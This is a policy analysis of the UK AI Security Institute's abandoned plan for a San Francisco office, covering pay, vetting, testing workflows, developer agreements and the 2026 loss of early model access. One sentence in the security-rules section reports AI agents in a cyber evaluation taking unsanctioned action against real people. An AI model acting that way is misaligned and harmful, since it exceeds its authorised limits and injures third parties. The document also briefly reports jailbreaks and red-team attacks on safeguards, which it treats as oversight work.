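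Between its June and July 2026 adverts, AISI raised base salaries by 4% to 7% and cut allowances by the same cash amounts. Total salary at each level stayed the same, but staff gained some pension. The maximum remained £145,000 for everyone below the senior leaders.

Most recruits probably earn much less than the ceiling. AISI expected to hire for its model transparency team at £85,000 to £95,000, with the next level up possible for exceptional candidates. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News, October 2026) implies an exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, the expected salary was $114,000 to $127,000, and the ceiling was about $195,000.

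### What similar work pays in the Bay Area

The closest comparison is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies what AI systems can do without human help and whether they could escape control. Someone qualified for AISI would often suit METR, and vice versa. METR (2026) advertised for an engineer to help run Inspect, the evaluation software that AISI created. AISI names METR as a possible collaborator for the model transparency team.

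In May 2024, the month of the San Francisco announcement, METR was offering research scientists $158,000 to $365,000 and research engineers $180,000 to $420,000. It later merged the two jobs. A March 2026 copy of METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* listing gives a range of $250,000 to $450,000, and a June copy of its *Member of Technical Staff* listing gives $286,000 to $503,000. Even the lowest of these 2026 salaries is well above the most AISI pays anyone outside its senior leadership.

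The pay gap is wider for security engineers. In July 2026 AISI advertised for a *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* on its usual pay scale. A month later METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security* offered $328,000 to $579,000. The jobs are not identical, but METR's minimum was about 1.7 times AISI's maximum. High rents and medical costs in the Bay Area offset some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

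METR describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", so they are a reasonable guide to base pay at the frontier developers. Developers can also offer shares, which may be worth far more than the salary. According to The Star, many of AISI's staff gave up packages worth millions of dollars. Hogarth sold his early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 investors were discussing a valuation of $900 billion. A stake held over that period could have grown as much as 225-fold, before dilution from later share issues. A researcher leaving a developer for AISI may face a similar loss in either city.

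Salaries at CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, show what a government can offer in the same market. In December 2025 CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advertised for an AI research scientist in Washington or San Francisco. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* gave the salary as $120,579 to $195,200, and the top of that range is almost identical to AISI's. The pay was only slightly higher for a San Francisco post advertised two months later in NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*.

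For that second post, NIST used a legal shortcut that lets American agencies hire faster in occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates". This is standard legal wording that applies to whole occupations, so it is weak evidence about San Francisco. CAISI does persuade some people to work in the city on government pay, since NIST lists a downtown office. But AISI would have been competing with CAISI for people willing to earn perhaps half what METR would pay them.

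### The cost of a ten-person team

The government never published a size for the planned office, so ten people is only an example. The table compares their salaries with the AI Security Institute's funding, which its *About* page gives as £66 million a year. The last column shows how many London researchers AISI could pay with the same money at £90,000 each, the middle of the salary range for the model transparency job.

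| Average salary in San Francisco | Ten salaries | Share of AISI's budget | London salaries for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 (the floor Reuters reported) | £0.75 million | 1.1% | 8 |
| $195,000 (about the top of AISI's and CAISI's scales) | £1.45 million | 2.2% | 16 |
| $350,000 (the middle of METR's March 2026 range) | £2.61 million | 4.0% | 29 |

The cheapest version, at $100,000, is unrealistic for experienced researchers. That is about £75,000 at the 2026 exchange rate, the top of the pay range for AISI's most junior technical level. METR's lowest research salary was $158,000 three months before Coulter reported the $100,000 figure.

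AISI could have afforded to pay each member of the team $350,000. Payroll taxes, health insurance and rent might add another third, bringing the total to about £3.5 million, or just over 5% of the budget. The share could be smaller in future, because HM Treasury promised AISI an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not give a period for this money, but if it were spread over four years, salaries alone would be under 3% of annual funding. Larger totals, such as the £240 million in Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem*, almost certainly cover several years, so they are not comparable with annual costs.

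The stronger objection is that AISI could spend the money on something else. At METR's rates, each San Francisco researcher would cost as much as three in London. A few researchers may be worth that, especially if they know from experience how a developer tests its models. An ordinary hire would not be, unless being near the developers made that person much more productive.

There is also a problem of fairness inside AISI. A salary of $350,000 is about £261,000, or 1.8 times the maximum for London researchers doing the same work. Embassies often pay local staff local rates, so the government could defend the difference. But AISI's best people in London could reasonably ask to transfer, and AISI would then be spending heavily to relocate staff it already had. Paying San Francisco staff on the London scale would avoid this, but the office would lose most candidates who cared about money.

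### Vetting and nationality rules

An office in California would have made it easier for some people to take the job, but it would not have helped them meet the residence rules for British security vetting. AISI's careers page gives a minimum of two years' residence for the two lower levels, the Counter Terrorism Check and Security Clearance, but AISI sometimes asks for more. In July, it told applicants for the security engineering post that they should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years to get Security Clearance.

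Many research jobs have more flexible clearance requirements. AISI requires everyone on the misuse red team, which attacks models' safeguards, to pass a criminal record check and basic security screening. It strongly prefers people who are eligible for a Counter Terrorism Check, but does not require this. An uncleared researcher in San Francisco could therefore have done plenty of useful technical work, but would have been less useful for tests that draw on secret knowledge of weapons or cyber-attacks.

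An American who moves to London starts building up British residence on arrival and may qualify for the lower levels of vetting after a few years, whereas someone who stays in San Francisco never does. AISI could have posted cleared staff from London, but they would have been people it had already recruited.

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality into technical roles, including research, and sponsor their visas. For non-technical roles it follows the civil service rules, which require Commonwealth citizenship, permanent or settled status in Britain, or another qualifying status. An American living in California would usually not qualify, so if the same rules had applied to the planned office, AISI would have had to send its policy and operations staff from Britain. It might have avoided the rules by employing people through the consulate, but that would not have helped with vetting.

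### People who would not move

Some good candidates surely would not leave the Bay Area. A researcher may have a partner with a career there, children at school or a parent who needs care. Moving is also a lot to ask for a short spell in government, and some AISI staff see their jobs as a "tour of duty". A Berkeley researcher who would never consider moving to London might still spend two years at an office across the bay.

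Immigration law also makes it risky for some researchers to move to London. Many of the area's researchers are foreigners, and those waiting for permanent residence may damage their applications by leaving the country. Even permanent residents can lose that status if they live abroad for too long. CAISI cannot hire any of them because it employs only US citizens. A British office in San Francisco could have hired permanent residents without sponsoring visas, which may be the best argument that it could reach people whom neither London nor CAISI could.

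Researchers on temporary visas would have been harder for the office to hire. METR tells applicants that it can probably sponsor an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, outside the annual quota. The quota exemption for government research bodies covers only American federal, state and local ones, so a British office would probably have needed another route. METR could offer these researchers an easier visa as well as much better pay.

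AISI could overcome some of the reluctance to move by paying people to relocate to London, which would cost less than employing them in San Francisco. METR pays a stipend to people who relocate to the Bay Area, so even a local employer expects some of its recruits to come from elsewhere. A £90,000 salary in London is £171,000 a year less than a £261,000 salary in San Francisco, so a one-off relocation payment of £50,000 would pay for itself in under four months. The payment would not help someone whose partner can't leave, and a researcher going from $350,000 to AISI's maximum salary would still take a pay cut of about 44%.

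Secondments would suit people who can come to London for a few months but not permanently, since a seconded researcher normally keeps their original employer and has a job to return to. AISI already takes people on secondment and on consulting contracts, and its 2024 partnership with Canada's institute was meant to allow secondments between the two. Seconding staff from AI developers would raise conflicts of interest. Universities and nonprofits are safer sources, though they would have to do without some of their best people.

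Working from California for a London team is a less likely answer. AISI wanted recruits to the model transparency team in the office three days a week, and it offers only occasional remote work abroad. It might relax this for an outstanding candidate, but what it offers in place of money is partly closeness to the centre of government. Its adverts promise direct lines to the prime minister's office and work with national security experts. A researcher in San Francisco would get less of both, so the office might have weakened one of the main reasons to accept AISI's pay.

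AISI can also fund people without employing them. By February 2026 its Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on making AI systems behave as intended, had chosen 60 projects and raised £27 million with its partners. That is an average of at most £450,000 per project, so the money for the ten San Francisco salaries at METR's rates would fund about six projects. Grants let researchers stay where they are and avoid the civil service's pay and nationality rules. They work well for research that can be made public, but a developer is unlikely to let a university grant holder test its unreleased model just because AISI is funding the work.

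## Records of model testing and contact with developers

Testing unreleased models depends on developers' trust more than any of AISI's other work. AISI had begun such tests by February 2024, three months before Donelan announced the planned office, and has apparently run them from London since. If AISI needed to be in San Francisco to work well with the companies there, there should be signs of trouble in the record, such as worse access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI than to those from Google DeepMind.

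### The testing record

According to Ilott and Leung, AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year. It worked with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If the 16 models include the five public ones AISI tested in April 2024, at most 11 were unreleased.

That winter, results became public from two of the pre-deployment tests that AISI and the US institute ran jointly on models from San Francisco companies. The models were an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* dates the results to 19 November and 18 December 2024, respectively. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* says OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, 13 days before its test results came out. Ilott and Leung had mentioned "several" joint exercises before either set of results was public, so the institutes probably kept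 others private.

AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, Beaumont reported. DSIT gave the same figure in its annual report, published in July 2026, and added that AISI had secured access agreements with the major frontier developers. AISI therefore tested at least 15 models in the 13 months after its first anniversary, about the pace of its first year. It had many more staff by then, so it was probably testing each model more thoroughly. The figure of 30 is a minimum, since it stayed the same for seven months while AISI kept publishing new evaluations.

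The AI Security Institute (AISI) published Zero Energy, its hardest cyber test so far, on 1 December 2026. The test is a cyber range, a simulated company network that models try to break into. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, describes a network with no deliberately planted way in, so a model has to find its own. AISI built its recent ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

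AISI ran all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which the public cannot do. OpenAI probably trusted the testers, since it allowed this. The outside help that AISI needed to build the test came from the NCSC in London. This evidence does not suggest that distance badly harmed AISI's relationship with OpenAI, though AISI may have lost time or information without recording it.

In July 2026, AISI reported that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It didn't need a relationship with the developers, their permission, or an office near them to test these models.

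### Agreements with developers

Dataconomy (2024) reported that OpenAI reached an agreement with AISI in June 2024. This was within weeks of the announcement of the San Francisco office, too early for the office to have helped. In 2025, DSIT signed broader memorandums of understanding with the three best-known frontier developers.

| Developer | Date | Signatories | Main terms concerning AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
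| Anthropic | Signed 13 February 2025 | Peter Kyle and Dario Amodei | Continued research on the capabilities and security risks of AI |
| OpenAI | Signed 21 July 2025 | Peter Kyle and Sam Altman | A possible new programme for sharing technical information |
| Google DeepMind | Published 11 December 2025 | Liz Kendall and Demis Hassabis | "Priority technical access" to frontier models, information exchange and joint research |

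Amodei, Altman and Hassabis were the companies' chief executives, and Kendall had replaced Kyle as technology secretary before the third agreement. All three memorandums are voluntary and not legally binding.

AISI is a small part of the UK government's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mostly about using AI in public services, supporting start-ups and securing the supply chain for advanced AI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) also covers data centres, and much of it describes what the two sides "may" do. Engadget complained in *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* that the OpenAI deal "doesn't tie anyone down". That describes the text fairly, but AISI already had a working partnership with OpenAI, which the memorandum proposed to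 expand.

Google DeepMind, which has its head office in London, made the firmest promise. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is the only one of the three agreements to promise access to models and to have a fixed term, 36 months. We would expect this if being close to a developer helped, but the formal party is Google LLC, of Mountain View, California. The agreement was also the last of the three, so British officials may simply have become better at asking for such terms.

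On the same day, AISI and Google DeepMind announced a separate memorandum on research. Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that Google DeepMind had worked with AISI on testing since November 2023 and would now share proprietary models, data and ideas. In *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, AISI also promised joint publications. One of the first research subjects was how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Joint research is slower and more open-ended than testing, and may well benefit more from having both teams in one city.

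Anthropic went much further than its memorandum. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how early consultations grew into an ongoing partnership over a year. The company gave the two institutes successive versions of its safeguards before and after release, models with different levels of protection, and internal documents about how the safeguards worked. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI worked with AISI on the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent between May and August 2025 and provided similar non-public material.

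Both companies wanted to look responsible, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted to keep their cooperation, so none of them had much reason to complain publicly about slow replies or missed meetings. Still, AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies provided the in-depth access the work required. The public evidence therefore doesn't show that Google DeepMind gave AISI better access than DeepMind's San Francisco rivals did.

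AISI has also made agreements with companies based far from San Francisco. In May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft, which is based near Seattle. Cohere, which signed a memorandum with the British government in 2025, is based in Toronto.

### How a pre-deployment test works

Before a test begins, AISI and the developer must agree on which versions of the model AISI will see, how AISI will protect them and what it may do with the results. Meeting in person can help with a difficult negotiation, but that requires only a few trips.

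*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) published in October 2024, describes how its researchers prepare for tests. They write and review their experiments in advance, including the scoring method and a draft report, so that they can start as soon as the model arrives. They call this preregistration. The work happens inside AISI, and being near a developer doesn't help with it. For tests that involve national security, it probably helps to be near the rest of the British government.

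The developer next gives AISI access to the model, which can stay on the developer's computers while AISI's software sends it prompts over the internet and collects the answers. AISI wants the version the public will use and a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. It also asks to be able to turn safeguards on and off and to train the model further. AISI can do all of this from another continent if the developer agrees. A nearby office would matter only if a developer insisted that testers use machines on its premises.

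AISI's automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results suggest a worrying new ability, staff spend another week or two looking for the limits of what the model can do. The most demanding tests, which use outside experts or compare people working with and without the model's help, can take several weeks.

AISI asks for regular technical discussions with the developer's evaluators before and during testing. These evaluators can explain how to get the best performance out of the model and share their internal results, which AISI uses to check its own. Being in the same city helps most at this stage, because a tester may need to know whether a strange result comes from the model or from a faulty setting, and can spend hours on the wrong explanation.

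AISI reports privately to the developer before the launch, if there is time. The developer's engineers then have to understand each weakness and decide what to do about it. Meeting in person could speed this up, especially when a finding is too sensitive to email, but a video call would often work just as well if both teams are at work at the same time.

Publication is the last step in testing. It often doesn't happen, and the office's location makes no difference to it. techUK (2024) reported that AISI keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can prepare a model to pass its tests, and that it publishes selected results without commercial secrets or material that might threaten national security.

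Under its security rules, AISI divides its staff into groups with different access and uses code names for each main company and each pre-deployment exercise. A San Francisco team working on unreleased models would have needed the same protections at a second site, and they are difficult to get right even at one. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and it later announced changes to its testing environment.

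### The eight-hour time difference

A fault that two people in the same city might deal with in a morning can wait nearly a day for a reply when the tester is in London and the engineer is in San Francisco. If the tester reports it at 10am, it is 2am in San Francisco. The engineer reads the message at 9am and replies at 9.30am, which is 5.30pm in London. The tester sees the reply at 9am the next day, 23 hours after reporting the fault.

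How much this matters depends mostly on how long the developer allows for testing. One unanswered question could waste a fifth of a five-day test but would hardly matter in a two-month test. OpenAI's outside testers had access to GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Few such periods have been published, so this one may not be typical, and the testers may not have spent all of that time testing.

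London staff can also work until 7pm during a test, which gives them two hours a day with colleagues in San Francisco. Anthropic wrote that it kept daily communication channels open with the British and American institutes during critical phases, and held frequent detailed technical discussions. The time difference can be useful, since AISI can send its findings at the end of the day and the developer can work on them while London staff are asleep.

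The planned office would have shifted some of this delay to contact with London. Its staff could have spoken to Anthropic's engineers throughout the working day, but they would have been eight hours behind AISI's managers, most of its researchers and the NCSC. They would have had to wait for decisions from London, just as the London testers waited for San Francisco. The office would have saved time mainly on questions its own staff could settle, so it would have needed senior people with the authority to make decisions.

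### Substitutes for an office

Developers were expanding in London while AISI was considering a move closer to them. OpenAI opened its first international office there in 2023. By July 2025 the office had more than 100 staff, including researchers and engineers who contributed to OpenAI's frontier models, according to OpenAI (2025). The UK government announced that the company planned to enlarge the office (*OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*). AISI's London staff work the same hours as OpenAI's staff there and can visit them in an afternoon.

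A London office only partly replaces access to headquarters, because the engineer who understands an unreleased model and the executive who decides when to launch it may still be in San Francisco. But staff in London can find the right person and press for an answer, which would have been much of the planned office's job.

Visits meet other needs. In November 2024, AISI held a conference in San Francisco in the same week as the international network's first meeting. The conference followed up commitments that 16 companies had made in Seoul to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models, and was meant to let developers compare how they write safety policies. The network's ten member institutes planned to discuss how to measure AI risks. The joint results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet also came out that week. AISI's delegation could therefore see most of the people that a permanent office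 would have served.

Conferences are a good way to discuss safety policies, which take months to write, but visits have to be scheduled, and developers don't time new models around them. Some official visits also don't involve AISI's work. For example, the DSIT (2025) press release for the Google DeepMind memorandum mentions a trip to San Francisco to look at AI in classrooms and the benefits of a trade deal.

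Seconding staff would be closer to having a real branch. The 2024 agreement with the US institute raised the idea of staff exchanges, and in 2025 the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, a technology agreement between the two countries, listed "exchanging talent" among the two institutes' aims. If CAISI had lent a few desks at its San Francisco base, AISI could have had people there for little more than the cost of flights and accommodation. There is no published count of how many people went.

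AISI presumably also has contacts through recruits who used to work at industry laboratories. A former colleague may answer a message that a stranger would ignore, even if the two live far apart. These contacts go out of date as people change jobs, and they raise some of the same questions about independence as an office near the companies would.

### The argument about informal contact

Supporters of an office could reply that the most valuable information may be what people mention in passing, which a list of successful tests leaves out. A tester in San Francisco might hear over lunch that a company had brought a launch forward by three weeks. An engineer might admit to doubts about a safeguard that the company's official answers would never mention. On this view, daily contact gives AISI earlier warning and more candid information, little of which would appear in the public record.

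The argument about early warning is the stronger of the two. AISI wrote in 2024 that independent evaluators often face time pressure, for instance shortly before a launch, and that this makes it hard to check the quality of their work. Even a week's extra notice could allow a much better test. AISI was considering another solution, doing most of the testing on an earlier, similar "proxy" model, but AISI would still need to know that a new model was coming before it could ask for the proxy.

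The promise of more candour is less convincing. AISI's own rules restrict information about a test to a named list of people who need it, and developers have similar reasons for secrecy, so a chance meeting in a café is a poor place to discuss an unreleased model. Most people allowed to discuss it are already working on the test and can call each other. They might be franker with someone they know well, but they could get to know each other during a visit or over a year of remote work together.

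Formal agreements can also provide some early warning. Google DeepMind's memorandum covers exchanging information on "indicators of accelerating AI progress" and emerging security risks. OpenAI's proposed programme for sharing technical information could do something similar. In July 2025 Feryal Clark, then a junior technology minister, told Parliament that AISI had ongoing discussions with all major developers about how they were putting their safety frameworks into practice. A company can leave bad news out of any of these exchanges, just as its employees can in informal conversation.

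Remote access and formal agreements were enough for AISI to test some of the most capable models in depth. The public record shows no test that failed because AISI was in London. When AISI lost early access for 17 days in 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri attributed the loss to a White House request rather than to poor relations with the companies. An office would probably have improved some rushed tests, but this benefit is much smaller than making the tests possible.

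### Why the effect of location is hard to isolate

AISI seems never to have had a San Francisco office, so nobody can compare its work before and after one opened. Too much else changed for the trend in its access to models to show whether an office would have helped. AISI grew quickly and built up a reputation, and a company that has had one useful test is more likely to agree to another. Models also became far better at cyber-attacks, which gave developers a stronger reason to want expert testers.

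Comparing developers doesn't show whether being near AISI improves a developer's relationship with it. Google DeepMind is near AISI, but it also began in Britain, employs many people there and has long-standing links with British universities and officials, any of which could explain a better relationship.

AISI also worked with its US counterpart, CAISI, which had a base in San Francisco and its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST said that the US institute would work closely with AISI to give both companies feedback on safety, and later credited the partnership with security improvements at both. AISI may therefore have received some of the benefits of a San Francisco office through CAISI, which would make its success from London look less dependent on location than it was.

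The public record also leaves out the most informative cases. The total of more than 30 doesn't show which tests AISI asked for and didn't get, or which started a week late. AISI's internal files on each code-named exercise probably contain the relevant dates, including when the developer first mentioned the model, when access began and when the model launched. If Google DeepMind regularly gave AISI more notice than Anthropic and OpenAI did, that would be some evidence that being nearby helps, although the comparison would cover only three companies.

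## The 2026 interruption of access and the limits set by American law

AISI seems to have worked well from London with companies in San Francisco, but in September 2026 it lost early access to some of their new models, apparently because the White House wanted American agencies to test them first. We can't know for certain whether a British team in San Francisco would have changed the outcome, but it seems fairly clear that the White House was making the decisions and that such a team could have done little to change them.

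### The withholding of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Kelly (2026) reports that the model has relaxed safeguards and that only approved partners can use it. Anthropic wrote that the model was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the American government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. It did not publicly explain why AISI had to wait.

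The Financial Times first reported the news about a week later. It said that Anthropic had given comparable American bodies access, and that no developer had previously withheld a major model from AISI before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Jones (2026) made a narrower claim in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, namely that Anthropic had never bypassed AISI before. The broader claim is hard to reconcile with the 2024 reports of developers failing to give AISI early access, though by 2026 AISI had come to expect it. British officials now feared that only the US government would review frontier models, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

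The Cabinet Office did not criticise Anthropic. It said that AISI was still working closely with the company and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Astra came out on 3 September, within days of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Each was its developer's most advanced model, but AISI got early access only to Astra. Distance can't explain the difference, because AISI was equally far from both San Francisco companies. The terms of release might explain it, since Astra was going to the public and Mythos 5.1 only to a short list of partners.

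The European Union's cyber security agency, ENISA, did not have Mythos 5.1 either. It began testing the older Mythos 5 that month, after months of talks.

### The White House request and its reversal

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cyber security policy, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters's summary in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Because an American and a British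 official both described the same request, there is little doubt that the White House made it.

The American official gave two reasons. One was that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This makes sense for models that can find unknown flaws in software, since agencies would want time to repair their own systems first, and every extra recipient adds some risk of a leak. The same concern would apply equally to British testers in San Francisco and in London.

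The other reason was "because they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If the White House simply believed that American agencies should get access to American products first, AISI could not have changed that view by testing more carefully.

The request formally concerned only the order of testing, but AISI's fuller tests take several weeks, so it may not finish them before the launch if it tests second.

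AISI had no legal power to object, and its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treated these as further models AISI would not get to test, but neither company had confirmed this. AISI could presumably try any model on general sale, as any customer could, but probably not the versions without safeguards.

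On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. Developers could again give AISI early access without "running afoul" of the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet responded to Reuters. The reversal allowed the companies to share models but did not require it. AISI's later results for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that at least OpenAI continued to cooperate.

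The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change behind the scenes, according to a Telegraph account cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had also met Donald Trump at the United Nations on 22 September, although it is not known whether they discussed AISI. On 9 October, Trump's AI task force had told developers to report security incidents, so the administration may have been warming to safety work in general. A friendly newspaper might give a minister's lobbying too much credit, but the only reported effort to secure the change was political and came from the British government.

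### When the White House made the request

The commonly cited length of the interruption, 17 days, is exactly the time between Politico's report of the request on 24 September and the Telegraph's report of the reversal on 11 October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri use this figure. The real interruption could have been longer or shorter, because journalists usually learn of such decisions some time after officials make them.

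No published account gives the date of the request, but it was clearly made by 24 September. Politico treated the withholding of Mythos 5.1 as a sign that Anthropic had agreed to the request, which would put it before 1 September. The official's description of a policy covering every new frontier model also suggests that it was not brand new. Butcher wrote that the White House acted in September and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, but the model came out on 1 September, so at least one part of this account is probably imprecise.

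AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra does not necessarily mean that the White House made its request at a later date. The request allowed OpenAI to share the model once American agencies had finished testing it. If they had already done so, OpenAI could have given Astra to AISI days after the request and still complied with it.

AISI may have missed Mythos 5.1 for a different reason. By July, the White House was approving the lists of partners that could use the restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a CNBC report described by Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Anthropic distributed Mythos 5.1 through one of these lists, so officials could have left AISI off it without making any special request about British testers. In that case, the request that Politico described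 might have come later, perhaps shortly before the 22 September launches.

The interruption therefore most likely ran from late August to 22 September. Counting to the Telegraph's report, it lasted about 40 days or more if the request was behind the withholding of Mythos 5.1, or less than three weeks if the request came just before the September launches. The end date is uncertain because the administration may have changed its mind some days before the Telegraph found out.

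### The export ban of June 2026

In September, for the second time in three months, American officials stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. The first time was on Friday 12 June, when Anthropic received a letter from the US Department of Commerce at 5.21pm Washington time. The letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

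The administration acted after a warning about a "jailbreak" of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found it. Fortune (2026) named the partner as Amazon. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had turned up only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find.

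AISI was one of the outside testers that attacked Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. A peer later told the House of Lords that AISI had found weaknesses. Anthropic then released the model. When the American government heard of a weakness, it took the model off the market in an evening. The weaknesses may have differed in seriousness, but the two governments also had different powers over the company.

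Downing Street spent the following weekend asking the White House to exempt Britain. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* cites a source who told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of this. Officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the ban for every country at once, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. On 26 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted a list of trusted partners for Mythos 5. On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

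The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules on what American companies may export, let it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia, will obtain the item.

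Lawyers doubted that these grounds were enough. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule had covered only model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and the Trump administration had declined to enforce it. The department had also said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had it. A rule about military intelligence in named countries was also an odd basis for a ban that covered every foreigner, including British officials.

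One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. The department lifted the ban a week later, with the legal questions still open. A developer that wanted to help AISI therefore could not assume that the courts would protect it from a second letter.

Nobody has published an order or a licence requirement from September, and most accounts describe a request, which the companies could lawfully have refused. But in June they had seen how quickly officials could turn a disagreement into a ban, so a request from the same administration would have been very hard to refuse, whatever the companies thought of AISI.

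### The status of a British office in San Francisco

The planned office would have been subject to American law. How that law applied would have depended largely on whether AISI's staff joined the British consulate, and DSIT never said whether they would.

The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, a 1963 treaty that both countries have joined, would have given a team inside the consulate a fairly strong legal position. Its list of consular functions includes promoting scientific relations and using lawful means to learn about commercial and scientific developments and report them home. Talking to developers fits this list well. Testing an unreleased model is less obviously consular work, but the convention lets a government give its consulate other tasks if the host country does not object.

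Consular staff have immunity from American courts for their official acts, and the authorities may not search or seize a consulate's archives. This would have helped AISI protect its test results. However, the convention requires staff to obey local law, and it lets the United States declare any of them unacceptable without giving a reason. Under the Foreign Missions Act of 1982, a foreign government must notify the State Department before it takes over a building, and the department has 60 days to object. The office would have depended on continuing American goodwill, as AISI's access to models did.

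Americans hired in San Francisco would have had much less protection than officials posted from London, because the convention gives few privileges to consular employees who are citizens or permanent residents of the host country. The American recruits could also have sued their employer. In *Holden v. Canadian Consulate* (1996), a federal appeals court ruled that Canada's consulate in San Francisco was not immune from a discrimination claim by a locally hired commercial officer. American recruits would also have paid Social Security contributions as if they were self-employed, because foreign governments don't pay the employer's share.

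The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 would have affected some of the office's work. It requires people who do certain kinds of work in the United States for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department and disclose what they do. The work covered includes public relations, trying to influence American policy, and representing the foreign government's interests to American officials. It does not include testing models, and the act exempts people who do only genuine scientific work.

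That exemption would not have applied in the situation that arose in September, because a researcher who urged American officials to let AISI see Mythos 5.1 would have been representing British interests rather than doing science. Accredited consular officers are exempt for this kind of work, and so are their employees if the State Department has their names and duties on record. A separate exemption for other foreign officials excludes American citizens. AISI would therefore have had a good reason to put the office inside the consulate and leave the lobbying to officials posted from London.

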